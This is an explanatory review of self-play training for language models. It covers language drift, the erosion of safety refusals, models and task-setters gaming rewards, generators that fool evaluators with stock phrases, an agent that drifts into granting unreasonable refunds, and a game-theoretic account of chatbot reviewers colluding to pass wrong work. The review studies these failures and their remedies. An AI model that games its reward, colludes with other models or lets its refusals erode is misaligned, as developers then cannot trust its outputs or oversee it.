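Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, let reward change what a speaker said but not how it said it. The speaker had to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. A captioning model, trained on human descriptions and then frozen, suggested 20 captions. A second network learned which one to send, based on whether the listener succeeded. With human listeners, this worked better than the alternatives, which included changing the captioning model under a KL penalty.

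The drawback is that the speaker can only say things the captioning model would already say. It can still improve a lot by choosing well among those captions. In a test with human players and similar pictures, a random correct caption led the listener to the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 97% when the human speaker could see both pictures and choose the caption.

Freezing the captioning model can't prevent every kind of drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, describes three kinds that Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished. Structural drift affects grammar, and semantic drift affects what words mean. In pragmatic drift, a person would interpret a message differently than the speaker expects. Suppose both pictures contain a tree, and the players settle on "there is a tree" for the one with the larger tree. The sentence is ordinary English, but it's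 true of both pictures, so it wouldn't help anyone else choose.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let drift begin and then tried to filter it out. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to create a teacher. Train the teacher in the game for a limited time.
2. Record the messages that the teacher sends in many rounds of the game.
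3. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited time.

The idea is that a student with little time to learn picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so it should learn what made the teacher more successful but miss much of the private code.

In the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 without lowering the English score. In most rounds, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's, which supports the explanation. The method depends on how long the teacher practices, though. In a simpler game, too little practice meant that imitation kept interrupting the teacher's progress, and too much let the language drift before the student copied it.

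Lu and colleagues also stopped the method partway through some runs and continued with ordinary training. The English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. The method had held drift back without removing the pressure towards it.

They compared this with mixing human translations into the training. With a small weight on the human data, the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. Two larger weights stopped the drift but left the German score 0.9 and 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. The human data may have limited the gains because it came from talks, while the game used captions. Freezing the French-to-English model limited the German gain even more, to 5.3 points.

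### Drift in larger models

All these networks were tiny by current standards. Today's chatbots start with much better English, and self-play often rewards the text itself as well as the partner's success. In Absolute Zero, for example, the task-setter has to write a program that Python can run, so a private language would earn no reward. GPT-3.5's negotiations also stayed intelligible over ten rounds. But a chatbot can still drift in style or subject while keeping its grammar.

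The Python answers in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* are an example of this drift. The researchers call such play "adversarial nonsense", which developed despite a KL penalty. After adding the quality score, they found that play could continue more or less indefinitely.

A second experiment suggests that the quality score may have made the model worse at some kinds of requests. The experiment started from a model that had already trained on a dataset of instructions and won 40.9% of comparisons with the original model. Self-play with the quality score raised this to 43.1%, while self-play without it lowered it slightly, to 40.0%. The version with the quality score improved from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational questions, but got worse on Koala, which contains typical requests from chatbot users.

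The researchers think this happened because the task-setter wrote its instructions in an orderly, structured style. The quality score, which was meant to correct one kind of drift, gives a point for such instructions and so may have encouraged another kind. Real users' requests are often disorganized and unclear.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, built several safeguards into a method for open-ended tasks. The task-setter writes a question *q* and a hint *h*, and the solver first answers without the hint. The task-setter's main reward measures how much less likely the solver finds its own answer after seeing the hint:

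$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

Here *a_t* is word *t* of an answer with *T* words. A large δ should mean that the question is hard and the hint is useful, but a long, rambling hint could also change the solver's probabilities. The task-setter therefore loses 0.03 reward for every 100 characters in the hint beyond the first 200. It also loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. These penalties partly replace a KL penalty, which the task-setter's training leaves out.

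The method then discards the half of the answer pairs with the largest δ, because they could pull the solver too far from its usual output. From the remaining pairs, the solver learns to prefer the answers it gave with hints to those it gave without them. The reference model is a frozen copy of the solver, but a new copy replaces it every round. As in Adversarial Taboo, this limits the drift in each round but not the total. Scores on AlpacaEval rose by as much as 3.74 points, so the solver remained usable, but that result doesn't show how far its language moved or which safeguard mattered.

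### When safety training wears away

A chatbot's refusal of harmful requests can drift for much the same reason as its grammar. Training a model to solve programming problems can also change whether it would help someone write malware, and the reward doesn't correct that change because it depends only on solving the problems. This kind of drift doesn't involve a private language between models, so it can happen without a partner.

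In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Absolute Zero models before and after self-play. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers also asked the two coding models to write harmful programs. One refused 31.3% of these requests before self-play and 0.6% afterwards, and the other's refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. The training tasks the models wrote for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

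Safety declined gradually in separate runs of 200 steps, with a test every ten steps. Extra safety training after self-play restored only part of the lost safety, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start.

The earlier models had not had the usual training as chat assistants, so they had less safe behaviour to lose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another method of learning from self-generated data. At first the models refused 96% to 99% of a set of plainly harmful requests. By the end they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

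How much self-play contributes to this is less clear. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve themselves, criticises the study by Shao and colleagues for comparing overall safety before and after training without tracing individual failures to the training. It also notes that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. Training the same models for just as long on human-written problems would help separate the effect of self-play from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

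Some evidence suggests that training a model on its own changing outputs is a problem in itself. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on its own harmless answers, so its teacher changed as training went on. The model became highly compliant with harmful requests. After also training models on answers from the unchanged initial model, the researchers attributed the failure to the recursive procedure. The model's scores on instruction following and mathematics didn't fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. The experiment had no opponent and wasn't self-play, but many self-play methods also train a model on its own latest outputs.

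A model's conduct can drift even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had one model play both a customer and a customer-service agent. The agent kept a record of its past replies and the ratings they received. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. From then on it favoured refunds regardless of the request. This change was sudden, unlike the gradual decline in the Absolute Zero models.

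### One hostile remark

Absolute Zero also reports some disturbing reasoning from its 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alapmi quotes a passage in which the model urged itself to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Such reasoning is a good reason to monitor these models, but it is very weak evidence that self-play makes them hostile.

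A model trained on human writing can write a villain's lines without sharing the character's goals. The remark may also reflect the game, which rewards the task-setter for problems that the solver usually gets wrong. Above all, a single passage doesn't show whether training made such remarks more common. To find out, a researcher would have to give the model the same prompts many times before and after self-play, count the hostile passages, and check whether the model's actions changed too.

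### What KL penalties and human data preserve

A KL penalty discourages some private codes much more than others. Suppose the original French-to-English model translates a word as "child" with probability 0.9 and as "punk" with probability 0.0001 (invented numbers). A model that always outputs "punk" has a KL divergence of about 9.2 for that word, compared with 0.1 for one that always outputs "child". With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.92 and 0.01. A KL penalty preserves meaning better than a reward for likely English does, because the original model's probabilities also depend on the French sentence.

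Now suppose the original model is equally likely to use either of two ordinary captions for a picture. A speaker that always picks the same one diverges from the original model by log 2, about 0.69, and receives a penalty of only 0.07. The penalty is the same whether the choice would help any listener or only the partner it trained with. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent pragmatic drift. Raising β would discourage choices that help only the training partner, but it would discourage generally useful choices just as much.

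The penalty has a different gap for conduct, because it applies only to the prompts used in training, and self-play on programming problems includes few or no harmful requests. A model could start complying with such requests without being penalised. The penalty may still help indirectly by limiting how much the weights change, but it doesn't measure the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

Human data also mainly preserves the behaviour it contains examples of. In Self-RedTeam, imitating the original model's answers to ordinary prompts (a substitute for human data) restored the trained model's conversational ability but reversed some of the gain in safety. A developer who wants to preserve several kinds of behaviour therefore needs examples of each and has to balance them against the reward for new skills.

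Liu and colleagues tested two more direct ways of preserving refusals. Adding a reward from a model that scores safety slowed the decline but also slowed the improvement in reasoning. Their own method identifies the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of all features, and penalises changes in their activity. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

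With this penalty, the models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved about as much at reasoning as they did without it. But they also refused some ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues report only that the models refused less than 18% of these, and a rate near that would still be a serious nuisance to users. They also give two different values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8. In their test on the Llama model, even a strength of 0.5 preserved only about 90% of refusals, so it is unclear which setting produced the main results.

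## How do the players earn reward without improving?

Reward exploitation happens when players raise a reward without doing what the designer wanted it to measure. The debate critic that condemned correct solutions did this, and so would an attacker that won by provoking gibberish. A model can also do it without a partner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) trained single models in small grid games, and training widened the gap between the reward a model could see and a hidden score for safe play. Self-play adds two opportunities for exploitation, because the players may supply the reward themselves by agreeing with or approving each other's answers, and the task-setter decides what the solver practises on.

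### When agreement is the reward

Without a verifier, methods such as R-Zero reward answers that many attempts share. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the reasoning: a model's most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single attempt, so it can serve as a label for the next round of training. But when the most common answer is wrong, the model earns reward for repeating it.

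Suppose a solver makes 16 attempts at a problem. Twelve give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. If each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, every wrong attempt earns 12/16 = 0.75 and every right one 4/16 = 0.25. The average reward is 0.625, so the wrong attempts have an advantage of +0.125 and the right ones −0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation, as many methods do, turns these into +0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely.

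If 14 of the next 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each of them earns 0.875 and a right one earns 0.125. Once all 16 give that wrong answer, each earns 1, so no attempt has an advantage and the solver stops learning from this problem. The average reward has risen from 0.625 to 1 while accuracy has fallen from 25% to zero.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out where this process ends. In a simple version of their model, a problem has *n* possible answers, and the probability *p_i* of answer *i* changes at the rate

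$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

The sum is the average reward, 0.625 in the example, so the first term raises the probability of answers that earn more than average. The second term represents exploration and pulls the answers towards equal probability with strength *c*. With ten possible answers and *c* below 0.1, the solver almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. With *c* above about 0.28, it eventually gives all the answers equal probability. In between, the result depends on how dominant the most common answer was at the start.

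No value of *c* turns a wrong majority into a right one, because the pull applies equally to all answers and never changes their order. Exploration can still keep the right answer from disappearing. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to agreement training on competition mathematics, the model was more likely to get at least one of 32 attempts right, but any given attempt was less likely to be right.

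#### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

This analysis considers one problem alone, but real training updates a model on many problems at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

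Wrong labels cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct marks at random, and the overall direction of the update stayed the same. They then reversed the same share by rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The update lost its useful direction because these errors all pushed the model the same way. Even with random errors, the direction stayed the same only within each step, and training on true answers still gave better results over a whole run.

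Longer training runs often collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its own answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and when it fell depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

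In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting gave lasting gains only to models with extra mathematical training. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people had collected the problems, so the errors had little in common. A chatbot that sets the problems could remove the protection this variety gave, because it can repeat the same flaw in thousands of them.

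### Survive or Collapse: which tasks enter training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the stability of self-play depends more on the reward or on the tasks. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters played both roles in a game like Absolute Zero's, limited to predicting the output of Python programs. The experiment varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** A grounded reward compares each answer with Python's output. An agreement reward is the share of 16 attempts that give the same answer, as in the example above.
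- **The task-setter's reward.** This is 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. The grounded version uses Python's output as the correct answer, and the ungrounded version uses whatever output the task-setter claimed.
- **The data gate.** This is a filter on the tasks that enter training. When on, it admits a program only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits anything in a readable format.

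Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. This removed two possible causes of the results, the model's familiarity with Python and Python's occasionally unpredictable outputs. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

| Task-setter's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Invented language |
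|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, every combination learned the Python task, even when neither player's reward depended on the truth. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, despite a KL penalty. Performance also fell on two related skills, working out a program's input and writing programs.

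The solvers rewarded for agreement failed as in the example. Within about 200 steps, their reward exceeded their true accuracy by almost 1, the largest gap possible. The gate prevented this even though it never checked whether the majority was right, probably because correct attempts at a well-defined program all agree, while mistakes can differ.

The solvers with grounded rewards failed because of the tasks. Without the gate, the task-setter wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Such output can change from run to run, so the solver learns nothing from having its answers compared with a single run. The task-setter's reward may have encouraged these programs, because the formula as written gives the full reward for a task that no attempt solves, whereas Absolute Zero's formula gives none.

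#### Where the gate matters less

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The invented language limits the second conclusion, because solvers with grounded rewards didn't collapse there without the gate. They finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they had started. Pu and colleagues explain that the language served the same purpose as the gate, since it can't produce an ambiguous output.

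The benefit of the gate is also less clear in that language. The score was 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it, a difference that means little because chance alone could easily move a score by four percentage points on a test of 150 problems. A narrower conclusion fits both tasks, which is that a grounded reward is useful only if a gate or the task format ensures that each task has a definite answer. The experiment also tested only two rewards for each role. A task-setter that earned nothing for unpredictable programs might have stopped writing them.

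#### How access to the truth can speed up collapse

Surprisingly, in the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward for the solver, collapse came sooner when the task-setter's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues argue that checking the task-setter against Python leads it to write clean, well-structured programs, which are the easiest for a solver to agree on. Attempts at a clean program probably cluster on a few plausible answers, so one answer soon gets a majority, which the reward then amplifies. Attempts at a messy program may scatter too widely for any answer to get a majority.

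This explanation is incomplete. With the gate on, the solver trained only on programs that ran reliably, and it stayed accurate with the same agreement reward, so something besides clean programs must have contributed to the collapse. In the invented language, the ungated run with the grounded task-setter also ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The Python result is better read as a warning that accurate checks on one player don't protect the other, rather than as a general law about speed.

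#### When the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues next let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. They found two thresholds when both players had ungrounded rewards.

With a leak of only 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind hardly changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. The second threshold was a leak of between 20% and 40%, where accuracy on new tasks fell from 0.651 to 0.004. A developer who watched only accuracy on new tasks would have had no warning until the solver was close to failing.

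The failure was even harder to see on a broader average that included other kinds of task. With a 40% leak, the model still scored 0.329, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. The average fell below the starting score only at a leak of 70%.

The researchers also trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps before introducing a 5% leak. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed strict throughout. This is puzzling, since the same leak had barely lowered accuracy when it was present from the beginning. It suggests that results vary considerably between runs and that the thresholds are approximate.

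A strict gate can leave the solver with too few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's outputs entered the training pool. The solver kept improving for a while by practising on old tasks, then stopped. Loosening the gate didn't help, because extra tasks got in only after training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead.

### Persuading an evaluator

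When a model judges whether an answer is right, several attempts no longer need to agree. But the player can then earn reward by making wrong answers more convincing.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The model, called the generator, wrote a solution. An evaluator then read the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The generator's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the same model was both generator and evaluator, so training changed both.

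At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as training with known answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or including empty claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to answer "yes" to survey questions.

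Adding more evaluators and averaging their judgments made the reward smoother but led to the same collapse. Even with four evaluators, three of them frozen, the generator found patterns that most of them accepted.

#### A few known answers

A small number of known answers helped much more. For some prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer before it judged the solution. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when they did it for 1%.

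They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator knows the answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for right solutions and 0.01 for wrong ones. If half the attempts are right, their advantage is

$$\tfrac12\,(\log 0.99-\log 0.01)\approx 2.3$$

Now suppose that on a prompt without a known answer, the evaluator already accepts everything, with probabilities of 0.99 for the most persuasive half of the attempts and 0.95 for the rest, so the persuasive attempts have an advantage of only about 0.02. A prompt with a known answer then has over 100 times as much influence as one without. The generator can't see which prompts have known answers, so stock phrases that hide mistakes are risky on every prompt.

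This remedy needs a few problems with trustworthy answers, and those problems probably have to resemble the rest of the training problems. The experiment covered only one subject, in which every problem has a short numerical answer.

#### Making the judge answer first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) looked for a remedy that doesn't require known answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to grade-school problems, judged its own solutions, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

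The wrong answers also fooled other models. Zhou had judges from three model families score them and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 65% during training. When Zhou used the judges' joint verdict as the training reward, the solver learned to satisfy all three.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while checking the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but this fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solution. Zhou's explanation is that a plausible solution sways the judge unless it has already committed to an answer.

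In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the solution and accepted an answer only if it matched its own. Zhou used this verdict as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the remedy prevented exploitation, but the solver's accuracy still didn't improve.

The test favoured this remedy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, and Zhou had left the solver plenty of room for error by not letting it reason before answering. When the solver could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The remedy also fails if the judge can't do the task. On programming problems, where the solution that a small judge rated highest was selected, making the judge answer first widened the gap. An 8-billion-parameter judge reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

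### How task-setters cheat

A task-setter usually earns reward for problems that the solver sometimes fails. It can earn this reward with problems that are hard for useless reasons, such as wordy problems that confuse the solver or ill-posed ones that have no right answer. It can also keep repeating a problem that has earned reward before.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this in an unusually long run of theorem proving in Lean, which started with 3,323 target theorems. For each target the solver hadn't yet proved, the task-setter wrote a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practice on. The task-setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's solve rate on that theorem, but it earned nothing if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

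After about 4 million attempted proofs, the task-setter began to write long theorems that ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". Such a theorem is true if any one of the alternatives is true, so the task-setter can add complications that often cause the solver to fail but leave the theorem provable. These theorems rose to more than 80% of the task-setter's output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions.

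The cheating was hard to see in the usual measurements. The task-setter was producing many more problems of suitable difficulty than before, but practice on them didn't help the solver prove more of the targets. Chen and Li (2026) address the same drift towards artificially complex theorems in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They propose choosing new theorems that make the training set more diverse.

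#### The Guide

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, a frozen model that scores each practice theorem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. It also adds a mark of 1 for redundancy if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. The score is

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

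but it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The task-setter's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. For example, a theorem with a solve rate of one quarter earns 0.75 for difficulty. If its relevance is 4, its complexity is 1 and it has no unnecessary assumptions, the Guide's score is 6 and the product is 4.5. A theorem that is just as hard and relevant but ends in a tangle of unrelated alternatives earns nothing.

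With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gain is only modestly convincing, although the guided run was ahead throughout.

The cheating task-setter still helped the solver more than a frozen one, whose problems the solver soon mastered. Showing the task-setter the targets mattered more. Without either the targets or the Guide, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

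The Guide's rules came from a long trial run in which the researchers looked for bad theorems and told the Guide to mark them down. The Guide therefore protects against faults people have already noticed. A task-setter might still find new ones, particularly in subjects where quality is harder to describe than for a theorem.

#### Penalties in G-Zero

G-Zero's penalty for long hints is large compared with δ, the reward for hints that change the solver's assessment of its earlier answer. A 400-character hint loses 0.06, slightly more than the average δ of the pairs that the method keeps.

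Huang and colleagues measure repetition by grouping questions with similar wording. Each question loses reward equal to its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 64, a unique question loses about 0.016, while each of 32 similar questions loses 0.5. A question or hint in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

These penalties catch only what they measure, so the repetition penalty, like R-Zero's, can miss reworded versions of the same problem and repeats from earlier batches.

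### Acting on the data or on the reward

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* keeps bad tasks out of the training data. G-Zero also filters its data. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the answer pairs with the largest δ, and they remove answers that are highly repetitive, echo the question, or are more than 2.5 times as long as the answer without a hint. Filtering by δ may also remove hints that give the answer away, but its measured benefit was small. Across seven measures, a Qwen3 model averaged 33.95 before training, 34.65 after training without the δ filter, and 34.96 after training with it.

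G-Zero's penalties, the Guide, the known answers and the judge that answers first all act on the reward. So does Jiang and colleagues' method, which multiplies the task-setter's reward for a planning problem by the results of checks on whether the problem is valid and whether the accompanying code finds the right answer. Multiplication is stricter than G-Zero's subtraction because an invalid problem earns zero however good its structure, whereas in G-Zero a large enough δ can outweigh a penalty for length.

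In Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues filter out tasks that have a malformed description or a goal that a program can't check, and they give the task-setter no reward for them. Filtering alone wouldn't teach the task-setter to stop writing bad tasks. Changing the reward does, but without the filter the solver might train on many bad tasks before the task-setter learned to avoid them.

Penalising invalid questions more harshly can reduce the share of valid ones. The task-setter in *Search Self-play* normally earned zero for an invalid question. *Search Self-play* reports that when the researchers made this reward negative, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward still rose, because the solver was practising on a shrinking supply of old questions and had begun to overfit to them.

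Negative rewards don't always have this effect. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for invalid software bugs, and their solver kept improving. The difference may be because the task-setter in *Search Self-play* learned from one question at a time. It could learn from a negative reward what to avoid, but not what to write instead, because it had no better question from the same prompt for comparison.

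## When do the players collude?

Players collude when they raise their joint reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the game. They don't have to intend it or exchange messages. The risk is easiest to see when chatbots check one another's work, because each affects the other's reward. Players can benefit from colluding because they receive the same reward, interact repeatedly, or share weights.

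### Two chatbots that review each other

Suppose two chatbots each submit a piece of work in every round and then review the other's. The work is correct 60% of the time, and a careful reviewer can always tell whether it is. A chatbot gets a reward of 1 if its partner accepts its work, and 0.5 if its verdict on its partner's work is right.

If both players review honestly, each has its work accepted 60% of the time and always gives the right verdict, so it earns an average of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 a round. If both accept everything, each always earns 1 for its own work and gives the right verdict 60% of the time, so it averages 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Both therefore earn more by letting all the wrong work through.

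Let *q* be the probability that a chatbot accepts wrong work, and *q*′ the probability that its partner does. The chatbot's average reward is

$$u=1.1-0.2\,q+0.4\,q'$$

Leniency lowers the reviewer's reward and raises its partner's by twice as much. In a single round, a chatbot cannot influence *q*′, so its best choice is *q* = 0 whatever its partner does, and honest review is the only Nash equilibrium.

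If both chatbots receive the sum of their rewards, accepting everything is best even in a single round, because accepting a wrong piece of work loses 0.5 for the verdict but gains 1 for the work. Partial sharing can be enough. If each chatbot's reward includes λ times its partner's, as in the negotiation game of Liao and colleagues, accepting wrong work is better than rejecting it once λ is above 0.5.

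Repeated dealings can have the same effect when each chatbot cares only about its own reward. Suppose each accepts everything until its partner rejects something, then reviews honestly ever after. The temptation to break this arrangement is strongest when a chatbot sees wrong work, because rejecting it earns an extra 0.5 now. In every later round the chatbot then earns 1.1 instead of 1.3. If each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, accepting is at least as good when

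$$0.5\;\le\;0.2\,(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\dots)=\frac{0.2\,\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\frac57$$

The threshold is the same if all rounds count equally but each has a 5/7 chance of being followed by another. The players then play 3.5 rounds on average, so collusion doesn't require a long relationship. The threat is credible because honest review is the best reply to an honest partner.

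This calculation shows that accepting everything can last, but not that training will lead to it. Honest review remains an equilibrium however much the players value future rounds. If both players know which round is the last, the collusion fails. Neither has a reason to accept wrong work in that round, so the threat of punishment can't deter honest review in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The players also need to remember earlier rounds. Many self-play methods train on separate conversations, and a chatbot that starts each one afresh can't punish its partner for what it did in the previous one.

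With shared weights, any change in the network changes both reviewers, so *q* and *q*′ are always equal and the average reward becomes 1.1 + 0.2*q*. Training raises *q* if it credits a change in the weights with its full effect on the score, including the effect of the copy's greater leniency. If it instead credits each verdict only with the reviewer's own reward and treats the partner as fixed, it counts only the loss of 0.2 and lowers *q*.

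In this example, a designer can close all three routes by rewarding correct verdicts more. With a reward of 0.8 per correct verdict, accepting everything would last only if δ were at least 10/11. With a reward above 1, honest review gives the highest joint reward, so the players have nothing to gain from colluding. However, the designer has to know which verdicts are correct, and may be using reviewers to find that out.

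### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that shared weights are a problem even in a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. (Their argument about defenders that always refuse doesn't depend on shared weights.) Let *J_D* be the defender's average reward and *J_A* = −*J_D* the attacker's. For prompt *y_A*, reply *y_D* and defender's reward *r*, they write the combined update to the shared weights θ as

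$$\nabla_\theta J_D+\nabla_\theta J_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction that raises a quantity fastest. When the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When a jailbreak succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because both roles share the same weights. The result, which they call self-consistency, is that the model avoids prompts it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones, and the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender.

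They also consider a small training step of size η that improves only the defender. Its effect on the attacker is approximately

$$J_A(\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J_D)\approx J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J_A,\nabla_\theta J_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. According to La Malfa and colleagues, a positive inner product would mean that the step improves both roles.

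This is impossible with exact gradients. The two objectives are opposite by definition, so their gradients are too. Their inner product is −‖∇*J_D*‖², which is never positive, and their sum in the first formula should be zero. The right-hand side of that formula isn't generally zero because it leaves out part of each gradient. It includes how changing the replies affects the defender's objective and how changing the prompts affects the attacker's, but not how changing one role's text affects the other role's objective.

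Training usually works in this role-by-role way, so the formula describes the update but not the exact gradients. Call the defender's part *g_D* and the attacker's part *g_A*. A training step moves the weights by η(*g_D* + *g_A*). If each role is then tested against a frozen copy of its previous opponent, its score changes by approximately

$$\text{defender: }\;\eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+\langle g_D,g_A\rangle\big),\qquad \text{attacker: }\;\eta\big(\|g_A\|^2+\langle g_D,g_A\rangle\big)$$

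Both roles can now improve against old opponents, although they still can't both score higher against each other. With separate weights, the inner product disappears and each role gains only from its own part. Sharing weights therefore helps both roles when the two parts point the same way, perhaps because knowing how jailbreaks work is useful for both attack and defence. It holds both back when the parts conflict. For example, if *g_D* has length 2, *g_A* has length 1 and they point in opposite directions, the defender changes by 4 − 2 = 2 and the attacker by 1 − 2 = −1 (both times η), so the attacker gets worse, as La Malfa and colleagues fear. If the parts pointed the same way, the defender would gain 6 and the attacker 3.

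Shared weights could therefore weaken the attacker, but the formula doesn't determine whether they do. A large network may keep the roles mostly separate, because each role has its own instructions. Paulus and colleagues also warn that the attacker may become too safe. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama attacker refused to write roughly a quarter of its attacks, which is consistent with this concern.

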